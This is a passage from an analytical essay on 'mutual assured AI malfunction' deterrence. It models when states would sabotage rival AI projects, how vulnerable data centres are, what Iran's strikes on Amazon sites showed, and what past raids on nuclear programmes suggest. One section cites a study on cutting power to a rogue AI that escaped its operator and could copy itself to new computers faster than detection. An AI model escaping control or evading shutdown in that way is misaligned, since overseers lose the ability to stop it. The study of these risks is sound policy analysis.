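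He also suggests combining threats with inducements, such as a credible promise to share the benefits of AI. A reward worth 5 that the leader receives only if it holds back would raise the defiance threshold to 150. Like punishment, the reward makes a bid less attractive, but it doesn't require an attack.

### Stopping voluntarily and attacking too soon

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a credible threat would work. They argue that a state loses essentially the same thing, its AI programme, whether it stops the programme itself or suffers a successful attack. If so, it has little reason to stop before anyone attacks.

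The model supports this argument if sabotage does nothing except stop the bid. With E at zero and p at 0.8, the defiance threshold falls to 20, below the sabotage threshold of 25, and deterrence is impossible. It becomes possible again only if sabotage works more than about 83% of the time. But a state that holds back may lose less than one that is sabotaged. It saves the money it would have spent on the bid and keeps its data centres and more ordinary AI work, which an attack might destroy. C and E represent these differences, so the argument depends on how large they are compared with the remaining chance of winning.

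Stopping could also hurt the leader more than the model has allowed so far, because it may make the rival more likely to win. Suppose that stopping raises the rival's chance of winning by ten percentage points. The leader's expected loss from stopping is then 0.1 × S, and the defiance threshold falls from 100 to 50. At thirty percentage points, the threshold falls to 25 and deterrence disappears. This loss grows with the prize, whereas the money saved by stopping does not. A leader therefore needs some confidence that its own threats are restraining the rival too before it stops.

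The RAND commentary also warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would scrutinise the other's AI work intensely without knowing when the critical moment had come, and the potential for misperception would be great. In the basic model the rival always knows a bid when it sees one. If it thinks there is only a probability b that a project is a bid, it will attack if

bpqS > K.

At p = 0.8, the rival needs to be at least 50% sure if the prize is 50, 25% sure if it is 100, and 5% sure if it is 500. A rival that believes the prize is very large can therefore end up attacking projects that are probably harmless.

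Such attacks would also weaken deterrence, because a state has less reason to hold back if it may be attacked anyway. If the leader thinks its ordinary AI work has an even chance of provoking the same damage, restraint saves it only half of E, and the defiance threshold falls from 100 to 60.

A rival that waits for better evidence may attack too late. Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state which reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks could prevent the attack. Suppose that sabotage works 80% of the time if the rival acts early enough, but that the rival acts early enough only half the time. Then p is effectively 0.4, and deterrence fails at any prize the two sides agree on. A rival that attacks sooner to avoid this problem will sometimes attack a harmless project. Only better information about the leader's work would reduce both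 risks at once, which is why MAIM's defenders emphasize inspection so heavily.

### Infinite prizes

Some arguments against sabotage-based deterrence depend on treating the prize as infinite. In one such game, each state can develop AI moderately, race for superintelligence or attack its rival, and the winner of the race receives an infinite payoff. Racing then looks better than restraint whatever the other side does, so deterrence fails.

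Assuming an infinite prize guarantees that deterrence fails if sabotage has any chance of failing, whatever the facts about data centres, cyberattacks or the intentions of governments. Any chance of winning an infinite prize, however small, has an infinite expected value. The leader would therefore still bid if sabotage stopped 9,999 bids out of 10,000, and no finite punishment could deter it. The defiance threshold is finite whenever p is below 1, so an infinite prize always exceeds it.

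Under the same assumption, a government would accept the certainty of nuclear war for a one-in-a-billion chance of success. The assumption also does not show that racing is better than restraint. If moderate development has any chance of reaching superintelligence later, its expected value is infinite too, so the two options cannot be ranked by expected value. And if losing control of a superintelligence counts as an infinite loss, a bid has both an infinite expected gain and an infinite expected loss, and their sum is undefined.

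An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, comes close to the same assumption. It puts the winner's gain from AGI "near infinity", calls the outcome fatal for the loser, and concludes that the logic of MAD no longer holds. If "near infinity" means enormous but finite, the claim can at least be debated. With a prize of 10,000, deterrence works in the model only if sabotage succeeds more than 99.8% of the time. Someone who thinks sabotage can't be that reliable still has to justify setting the prize at 10,000.

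### A leader that races regardless

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to both Abecassis and the RAND commentary. They do not believe that a state would pursue dominance whatever the consequences if it expected a strong response. In the model's terms, they think the prize is below the defiance threshold. Even if a state did pursue dominance, they expect MAIM to slow it, burden it with the cost of protection and expose its intentions.

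The model supports their point about slowing. With a prize of 200 and p at 0.8, the leader bids despite the threat, but sabotage cuts its chance of success from 50% to 10%. The rival's expected loss falls from 100 to 30, including the cost of the attack. A threat that fails to deter can therefore still be worth carrying out. However, this supports sabotage more than deterrence, since the two sides end up in the conflict the threat was supposed to prevent.

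The money that a threat forces the leader to spend on protection is a less reliable benefit. Suppose the leader spends 4 on hardening and lowers p from 0.8 to 0.7. Its costs rise from 10 to 14, but it is more likely to succeed, and the defiance threshold falls slightly, from 100 to 93. If the rival is going to attack anyway, a sensible government will pay for both the bid and the protection only when the prize is above 93. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the leader would have more to spend on research if nobody threatened it, but once the threat exists, spending on protection weakens it.

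A state that hardens its project and ignores repeated warnings also gives its rivals evidence that it is making a bid, which raises b and makes a mistaken attack less likely. The evidence is imperfect because a state might also harden its project to keep out thieves and terrorists. Hendrycks and Khoja say that rivals with enough confirmation could justifiably consider "sober next steps". Rivals who know more about the leader's intentions may therefore attack more harshly, though they would choose their target better.

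MAIM's defenders also reply that the dangers belong to the race itself. This is partly right, since the rival's decision to attack depends on p, q, S and K whether or not anyone recommends MAIM. But policy can change these quantities. Under MAIM, states would leave their projects vulnerable, which leads to a fight when the prize is 150 and p is 0.8. If the leader had made its project resilient enough to lower p to 0.1, the rival would not have attacked and would have had to accept a 50% chance that the leader won. MAIM's defenders can reasonably argue that this outcome is worse, but they would then be defending a policy choice, not just describing the race.

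### The prize in models of the race itself

The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines how the prize affects a race in which sabotage is not an option. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first drops to x, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

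When both countries keep to the baseline, each expects (A + B)/2. If one of them accelerates alone, it expects (1−x)A + xB − c. It therefore gains by breaking ranks if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the left-hand side is smaller than c, the game becomes a coordination game, and mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by abandoning it alone.

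The size of the prize is A − B, the difference between the value of coming first and the value of coming second. Suppose A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.2 and c = 20. A country gains 0.3 × 80 = 24 from its better chance of being first, which is more than the cost of 20, so both countries accelerate. If A falls to 60, the gain is only 12, and restraint becomes stable. Raising B from 20 to 60 would have the same effect, so giving the loser a share of the prize can support restraint as well as shrinking the prize does. Restraint is still not assured, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too.

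In a second version of the game, countries choose their pace repeatedly and AGI may arrive in any round. They weigh the prize they might win by accelerating against the returns from less advanced AI in the meantime, so the same prize is more tempting when AGI seems close. In the example with A at 100, departing from the baseline pace brings a net gain of 4 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, an extra return of about 0.44 per round from the baseline pace is enough to keep the countries cautious. If the chance is 50%, the extra return has to be 4.

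Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks. If a country accelerated alone, adding sabotage to their game would either impose an extra loss on that country but not its rival, or bring that country's chance of being first back towards 50%. Either change would make restraint easier to sustain, provided the rival was willing to attack. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also for RAND, does let the United States and China sabotage each other. In its simplest game, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage because it is each side's best strategy. The prospect of "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough makes the situation less stable, while shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

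Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about shared risks. He models a race that has already begun, in which the loser gets almost nothing and a catastrophe would harm both sides equally. A state that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous AI faces the catastrophe whether or not it deploys first, so the size of the risk doesn't affect its decision. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which states deploy an AI even though they expect a net loss after accounting for the risk. The same reasoning explains why a country in the RAND game accelerates when it expects its rival to do so.

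Tan proposes sharing the prize and imposing a private liability on whoever deploys an unsafe AI. Sabotage could serve as this liability, because its cost, E, falls only on the state that makes the bid and does not cancel out. But he finds that the liability would have to be at least twice the cost of the catastrophe to each side. If the catastrophe is close to extinction, that is far more than the loss of a few data centres.

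Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by varying the size of the prize. In their model, two states choose whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The winner's advantage ranges from 0 (no benefit from coming first) to 1 (the winner takes everything). The smaller this advantage is, the less states need to fear uncontrolled AI for a mutual pause to be stable. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the US and China.

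Roussel and colleagues also find that the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level, because a little corner-cutting could then decide who wins. This complicates the view of one of MAIM's defenders that a small, steady gap between rivals reduces the incentive to attack. A state has less to fear from a rival that is only slightly ahead, but it also has a better chance of overtaking that rival, and trying to do so could open the gap both sides feared.

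## How easily can sabotage stop an AI project?

The model in the previous section treated vulnerability as a single number, p. Its value depends on what an attacker hits, how often it can strike again and what the developer has in reserve. That value has to be estimated from the layout of the AI industry, from exercises and, since March 2026, from attacks on commercial data centres in the Persian Gulf.

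### Concentrated computing and weak security

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI projects are highly vulnerable to sabotage. Most of the computing power for AI sits in large data centres, and only a few companies can make the chips that run the most capable models. Taiwan is central to that production, so a crisis there would affect developers almost everywhere. An interruption in chip production would leave existing data centres running, but it would slow their expansion and make it harder to replace whatever an attack destroyed. Large sites are also hard to hide. They write that if the United States built a national superintelligence project in the desert, satellites could easily observe it and a rival could strike it first.

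They consider the developers' security weak too. They think one undiscovered flaw in office messaging software or staff phones would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also expect that insiders, willing or blackmailed, could damage a project without anyone noticing immediately. The results of training a large model are somewhat unpredictable even when nothing has gone wrong, so engineers might blame a disappointing model on bad luck.

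Jason Ross Arnold doubts that MAIM would work, but he agrees that security is weak. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he called it "shockingly lax" even at the biggest Western laboratories, though he saw some signs of improvement. He thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. If he is right, covert sabotage threatens an American project more than a Chinese one.

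### What hardening would cost

According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, so a state determined to protect its project might put it deep underground. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and that the project would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be a hard engineering problem, and adding many more chips later could be nearly impossible. Hackers and disloyal staff would still be a danger, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

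The cost of sheltering data centres is a weaker obstacle than it looked when the paper came out in March 2025. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The shelter may be a small part of the total cost. Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* cites a bunker builder's estimate that building underground costs about twice as much as building above ground. A concrete shelter the size of an average data centre might cost $200 million, before energy, cooling and servers. The largest AI sites are much bigger, but a government that believed the prize was very large could probably afford to shelter them.

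Construction time is a harder problem. If an ordinary site takes two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten, and a rival six months behind would have ample time to overtake the leader. A leader that moved its whole project underground would delay itself longer than most attacks could. It could keep working above ground while it built the underground site, but its main site would then stay exposed during the years when the race might be decided.

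Cheaper measures offer less protection. In *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report a security company's estimate that perimeter walls, protection for servers and similar features would add about 5 to 7% to the cost of a data centre, or $1 billion to $1.4 billion for a $20 billion site. The company sells blast-proof panels, so it has an interest in making hardening look affordable. Such features could also mitigate only some of the threat from drones and missiles. Mazarr also recommends concealment, dispersal and spare capacity, which protect the work by giving an attacker more places to find. Even if these measures worked, they might not make the rivalry more stable.

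### Why an attack may only slow a project

In his analysis for MIRI, David Abecassis argues that developers could recover from most sabotage. They monitor a model closely as it trains and keep earlier copies of it. If they discover tampering, they can resume training from the last good copy. They lose the computing done since then, and perhaps some time working out what happened, but keep their software and expertise.

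Abecassis and MAIM's defenders therefore disagree about how often engineers would notice sabotage. They may have different kinds of attack in mind. A subtle attack could go undetected for a long time and leave the model slightly worse, while one severe enough to ruin the model would probably be easy to notice. A saboteur would benefit most from an attack that is both damaging and hard to detect, and neither side has shown how often that is possible against a well-run laboratory.

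Attacks on hardware have a different weakness, in that they rarely reach every machine. Abecassis's example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. It probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have, whatever its effect on the programme as a whole. AI chips may be harder to reach, since they vary in type, owner and location. Once operators noticed that their machines were being destroyed, they could switch off the rest.

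The record of cyberattacks also gives some reason to doubt that sabotage would be easy. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving the states with the best cyber forces. Severely damaging one chosen target seems harder than doing minor damage to many. However, the paper draws partly on research from 2022, before AI systems could do much hacking. Better AI could help attackers find flaws as well as help defenders repair them.

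Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could physically attack the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The number of targets depends on what the attacker wants to achieve, so this need not contradict the claim that AI computing is concentrated in large data centres. An attacker might need to disable only one site to interrupt a training run. To end a country's ability to train advanced models, an attacker would have to destroy most of its large data centres and then prevent it from rebuilding them. A saboteur under MAIM would need to do more than the first but less than the second, destroying enough computing capacity that the developer could not simply move the project elsewhere.

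Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people act out the decisions of governments and others as AI advances. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both projects but did not stop either. He had not yet encountered a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that this is a small sample. The results also depend on how much damage the organisers decide each attack does, so they are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what would happen.

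Sabotage cannot stop some sources of AI progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips do not depend on any particular data centre. Developers will eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced systems without giant sites, as both improve and as they learn to spread training over many locations. On this view, projects become less vulnerable over time, and sabotage can hold back only those that still need the most computing.

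### Cutting off the electricity

An AI data centre needs a great deal of electricity, so a saboteur might try to stop it by attacking its power supply. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, October 2026), examined the related question of whether American authorities could cut the power to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. It concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law.

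Colgan and colleagues rank disconnecting a data centre from the grid as the last of six possible responses, after measures such as revoking the AI's credentials and shutting the facility down. They call it at best a weak backstop, partly because data centres in two recent events lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power at the site.

The study is about American law, and a foreign saboteur would not need a court order. Backup power would make it harder for either a court or a saboteur to stop the work. Generators need fuel, so an enemy that could keep the grid connection out of action for long enough might still succeed. But a short blackout could do the developer very little harm, and a long one would probably require repeated attacks on power equipment that also serves homes and hospitals, which would go far beyond a limited strike on an AI project.

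Colgan and colleagues also note that running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. The sites that could run it are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than the sites that could have trained it. A saboteur has its best chance before training ends. After that, it may have to find many copies. Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting the power is unlikely to stop an AI that can move to new computers faster than anyone can detect it.

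### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones. A strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls these the first physical attacks on the public cloud, the data centres whose owners rent out computing power to many customers.

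The attacks were cheap compared with their targets. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), one person asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could take out. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

The expected recovery time kept growing. On 3 March, AWS said recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). During a later truce, Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported that repairs would take several months. The attacks then resumed. In July, Iran claimed to have hit Amazon sites in Bahrain with missiles, and satellite images showed damage to two data centres there, according to Fattah and colleagues.

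AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate enough that one should keep working if another fails. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) recounted that AWS's Bahrain region lost a second zone in April and went completely offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the UAE. It said the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its backup arrangements could withstand. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reported that AWS could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. More than six months after the first strikes, AWS had no date for restoring service and did not plan another update on Bahrain until early 2027.

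This is good evidence that large data centres are fragile. But most of AWS's customers did not have to wait six months to resume work. Haranas quoted the company as saying that most had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, so the strikes interrupted much of the work in those buildings only briefly.

An AI developer might find it harder to move. It could keep copies of its model elsewhere, but to continue a very large training run it would need a huge number of advanced chips that could work together. An executive at one of Amazon's partner firms told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity already is. Axios reported that the Pentagon and other American security agencies have little spare capacity to replace what they might lose in wartime. Losing one large site could therefore delay a leading AI project for much longer than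 it delayed a bank in Dubai, though for less time than it would take to rebuild the site.

The strikes did not persuade the Gulf states to give up their AI plans. Work continued on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, whose developer still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of 2026. The Saudi company Humain said its own plans for more than six gigawatts were on schedule. Some foreign investors became more cautious, but Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argued that Iran had wanted to create hesitation about such projects and had failed. The UAE may respond by building better protected sites. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the UAE was considering underground data centres.

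Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf are only a partial test of MAIM. Iran was already at war, so it did not have to decide whether a data centre was worth starting a war over. The Gulf is also within range of its drones. Iran was trying to hurt the United States and its partners, and had not promised to stop if the Gulf states abandoned a particular AI project. A Chinese attack on data centres in Virginia would be technically harder and politically far more dangerous.

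### Missing a real bid and attacking a harmless project

A saboteur also has to know which project to attack, and when. Arnold calls this the observability problem and describes two possible errors. A false negative means missing a real bid, for example if American spies fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory has adopted a powerful new model design. A false positive means attacking a harmless project. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was actually preparing a national cloud computing service.

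Arnold thinks governments are likely to watch the wrong signs of progress. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to observe, but new algorithms, model designs and more efficient uses of data can matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. DeepSeek had needed much less money and infrastructure than the leading American developers, so a government that judged the company's progress by the size of its data centres would have underestimated it.

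There may also be too many projects to monitor. Arnold counted at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, some with several sites, as well as others in Europe. Spying on them all could cause a crisis, because information about how close a rival is to superintelligence might also help the spy's own country get there first. Each side would have reason to hide its work and spread false information about it. If both feared that the other was about to attack, each might attack first.

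RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the data centres it hit in the Gulf. Iran's Revolutionary Guard told state media that it wanted the attacks to reveal what part the sites played in enemy military and intelligence work. Cloud companies do not publish lists of who uses which building, and they can move work between regions. A government that identified the data centre running an AI project might find that the project had moved by the time it attacked.

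Even a government with perfect information about a rival's laboratories would have to decide where to draw the red line. Abecassis warns of "salami slicing", a strategy of advancing in steps that are each too small to justify a response. AI could do a growing share of AI research without any obvious moment at which the research became fully automated. A model built to be good at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not its developers intended this. Further training or better tools can also improve a model after its main training has finished. Developers often cannot predict how capable a model will be, and a foreign government would know even less than they do.

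Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", with no obvious threshold at which to attack. Arnold worries instead about a breakthrough so fast that rivals have no time to respond. MAIM would work best between these extremes, if the final stage were distinct enough to recognise and lasted for months. Hendrycks expects an intelligence recursion to be like this, but MAIM depends on his being roughly right about its speed.

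### Relying on missiles

An AI project can be vulnerable to missiles without being vulnerable to covert sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary because milder measures would be enough. But those measures could stop working, leaving only the threat of missiles, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn about in *Against racing to AGI*. They expect security to improve as AI projects become more important, partly because developers could use large numbers of AIs to find and repair flaws in their software.

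They worry about how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a government wrongly believes that its rival is training its most advanced AI in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work. If the government is able to sabotage the project covertly, it could try something limited and wait for more information. If it has only missiles, it must either allow what it believes is a bid for dominance or bomb another great power's territory and risk nuclear war.

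The danger could arise even if most projects remained vulnerable to cyberattack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that one state might lack the skills to attack, or that one especially worrying project might be too well defended. In either case, a state would see few other ways to protect itself. AI also changes so quickly that leaders might have to keep revising what they consider dangerous.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends on security improving faster than the means of attack, which is not certain. But MAIM gives developers a strong reason to improve security, and much of the security that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends against terrorists would also hinder a foreign intelligence service. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not conclude that states should abandon deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they cannot say which risk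 is greater.

### Delay and denial

Sabotage deters a builder only if the builder expects lasting denial, meaning that it will never get what the project was meant to provide. A builder that expects only a delay still has nearly as much reason to try.

The saboteur, however, has to deny the leader the prize, and a delay long enough for a rival to catch up can do that. A series of shorter delays could have the same effect. Suppose the leader needs nine more months of work, its rival needs fifteen, and the rival can attack every six months. If each attack destroys four months of progress, the leader suffers two attacks and finishes after 17 months, two months behind its rival. If each attack destroys six months of progress or more, the leader never finishes. If each destroys only one month, the leader finishes after ten months and still wins.

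The outcome therefore depends on whether the rival can keep doing damage faster than the leader can repair it, and on whether the leader strikes back. Sustaining the damage is much harder than carrying out one successful attack, because developers who discover sabotage will look for more of it, and they can improve their security and keep more copies of their work. Covert sabotage is the easiest kind to begin, but the evidence suggests that it mostly causes delay. Physical attacks have put Amazon's sites in Bahrain out of use for much longer, but Iran made them openly and repeatedly during a war. A rival that used such attacks to keep a great power from getting superintelligence would probably have to be ready to go to war with it.

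## What do past attacks on nuclear programmes show?

Nuclear programmes offer the closest historical record of governments deciding whether to use force against a rival's most threatening technology. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear work. Some attackers feared the weapon much more than others, and some targets were much easier to destroy, so the record gives some idea of how much the stakes and the target's vulnerability each affect the decision to attack.

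### Why an expected shift in power can cause an attack

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can offer its rival generous terms today, but it cannot bind itself to keep them. Once it is stronger, it can demand better terms, and no higher authority will stop it. Its rival can foresee this and may choose to fight while its own chances are still good.

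This can happen even if neither side is aggressive or misinformed. In Fearon's model, the two governments agree about who would probably win a war and understand each other's aims perfectly. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept after the balance of power has shifted, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack it later.

Fearon's declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1−δ)².

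Here p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, and p₂ is its chance from the next period on. (The earlier model used p for something else, the vulnerability of an AI project.) c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much both states care about the next period compared with this one.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simpler condition for states that care about the future almost as much as the present. If war destroys a fraction d of whatever is in dispute, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ, the declining state is sure to prefer war if

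Δ(1−d) > d.

Suppose the rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and will have a 70% chance from next year on, and that war destroys 20% of what is at stake. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the total. If it waits, the rising state can expect that same 0.56 from fighting and will not settle for less, which leaves the declining state with at most 0.44, so it does better to attack now. Both states would prefer a permanent split of 65% for the declining state and 35% for the rising one to war this year, but the rising state would abandon that split next year.

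At this level of destruction, only a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If war would destroy half of what is at stake, no shift could be large enough to lead to war.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and argues that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of war before any state builds it. Fearon also writes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its new strength or giving some of it away, as European powers did when they let their rivals gain territory in compensation. Under MAIM, the state leading in AI would similarly leave its data centres exposed, which would give its rivals less reason to attack early.

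In both formulas, the winner of a war gets its way permanently. A raid on a reactor usually costs far less than a war, so a smaller shift can justify it, but the raid may only delay that shift. The length of the delay depends on how vulnerable the target is, which neither formula includes.

### The decision not to attack China

In the early 1960s, American officials expected China to become the fifth nuclear power. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann's survey of past cases, describes President Kennedy as deeply concerned and seriously interested in using force. His options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs into the mainland to destroy important plants.

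By contrast, a State Department planning paper written in April 1964, under Kennedy's successor, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify great political damage or high military risks, because China would have a few simple weapons and the United States already had thousands. The paper also said that American intelligence had probably not found all the important facilities, and that an attack was likely to gain a few years at best.

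The United States did not attack China's nuclear programme, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Fuhrmann attributes the decision partly to the military drawbacks of an attack. But officials also doubted that a Chinese bomb would change much or that an attack would work well, so we cannot tell from this case which consideration was decisive.

### Single targets in Iraq and Syria

Israel's leaders thought an Iraqi bomb would threaten their country's survival. After Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and that Israel would have been lost. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, which made the threat easier to believe.

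The target was also unusually exposed, because Iraq's programme depended on one main facility, Osirak. Even so, Iranian jets did only minor damage when they bombed it in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran. The later Israeli raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

The Osirak raid may have given Iraq's effort to get a bomb its real start. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), a history by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer based on new Iraqi sources, found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. The programme was very inefficient, yet by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

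If she is right, the attack made Saddam want a bomb more and made his programme harder to find, so it changed both things that this comparison is meant to separate. During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites, but some escaped, partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. A government that bombs a rival's AI project might likewise convince the rival that it needs advanced AI and teach it to hide its next attempt.

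The Osirak attack also gives reason to doubt that inspection would keep AI rivals calm. Israel bombed the reactor even though France had supplied it for peaceful use and it was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog.

In 2007, the United States and Israel reached different decisions about bombing a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the air force could have destroyed it, "no sweat", but he refused because he expected severe political consequences from bombing a country without warning or an announced justification. Israel bombed the reactor itself that September.

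Either air force could easily have destroyed the reactor, so its vulnerability cannot explain why only one of them attacked. The most likely reason is that Israel feared a Syrian bomb more, though it may also have been less worried about foreign criticism. Few leaders condemned the raid. Syria bulldozed the ruins and did not build another reactor, so the attack seems to have stopped the programme, although the civil war that began in 2011 would have made it hard to resume.

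Israel struck reactors in Iraq and Syria without warning. The raids are evidence of what sabotage can achieve, but they provide little evidence of whether either country would have stopped if Israel had threatened it first.

### From Stuxnet to the bombing of Iran

Iran was a harder target. Writing before the recent wars, Fuhrmann listed six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy to set the programme back significantly. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, described an Iranian bomb as a threat of annihilation. President Obama kept force as a last resort but did not publicly threaten to bomb Iran.

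The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. The attack showed that covert sabotage can reach even a buried plant with no internet connection. Iran replaced the centrifuges and continued enriching.

Stuxnet was also poorly suited to deterrence, because the secrecy that helped it do damage kept it from serving as a warning. It made the centrifuges fail while their operators saw normal readings, so for some time Iran's engineers could mistake sabotage for poor equipment. A saboteur can deter without revealing its identity, as MAIM's defenders point out, but the victim must know that it is being sabotaged.

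Years of threats did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment either. It accepted strict limits under a 2015 agreement that also gave it sanctions relief, but the agreement later collapsed. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one whose condition is uncertain, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

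Iran had told the IAEA about that plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit on the 13th and had to cancel. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material.

Iran's enriched uranium is a bigger problem, because experts believe that most of it survived the attacks. Beforehand, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Enriched further, that would be enough for as many as ten bombs. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites one estimate that between 265 and 287 kilograms are buried at Isfahan. Much of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move them without heavy equipment if it could reach them.

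The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. One of President Trump's aims was to ensure that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). More than five months later, Ynet reported that the strikes had significantly slowed Iran's nuclear programme but not eliminated it, according to officials and experts.

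Fuhrmann had mentioned that Iran might retaliate by closing the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil exports. Ben Ari (2026) reports in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that in August Iran was still disrupting traffic there and the war was draining American military stocks.

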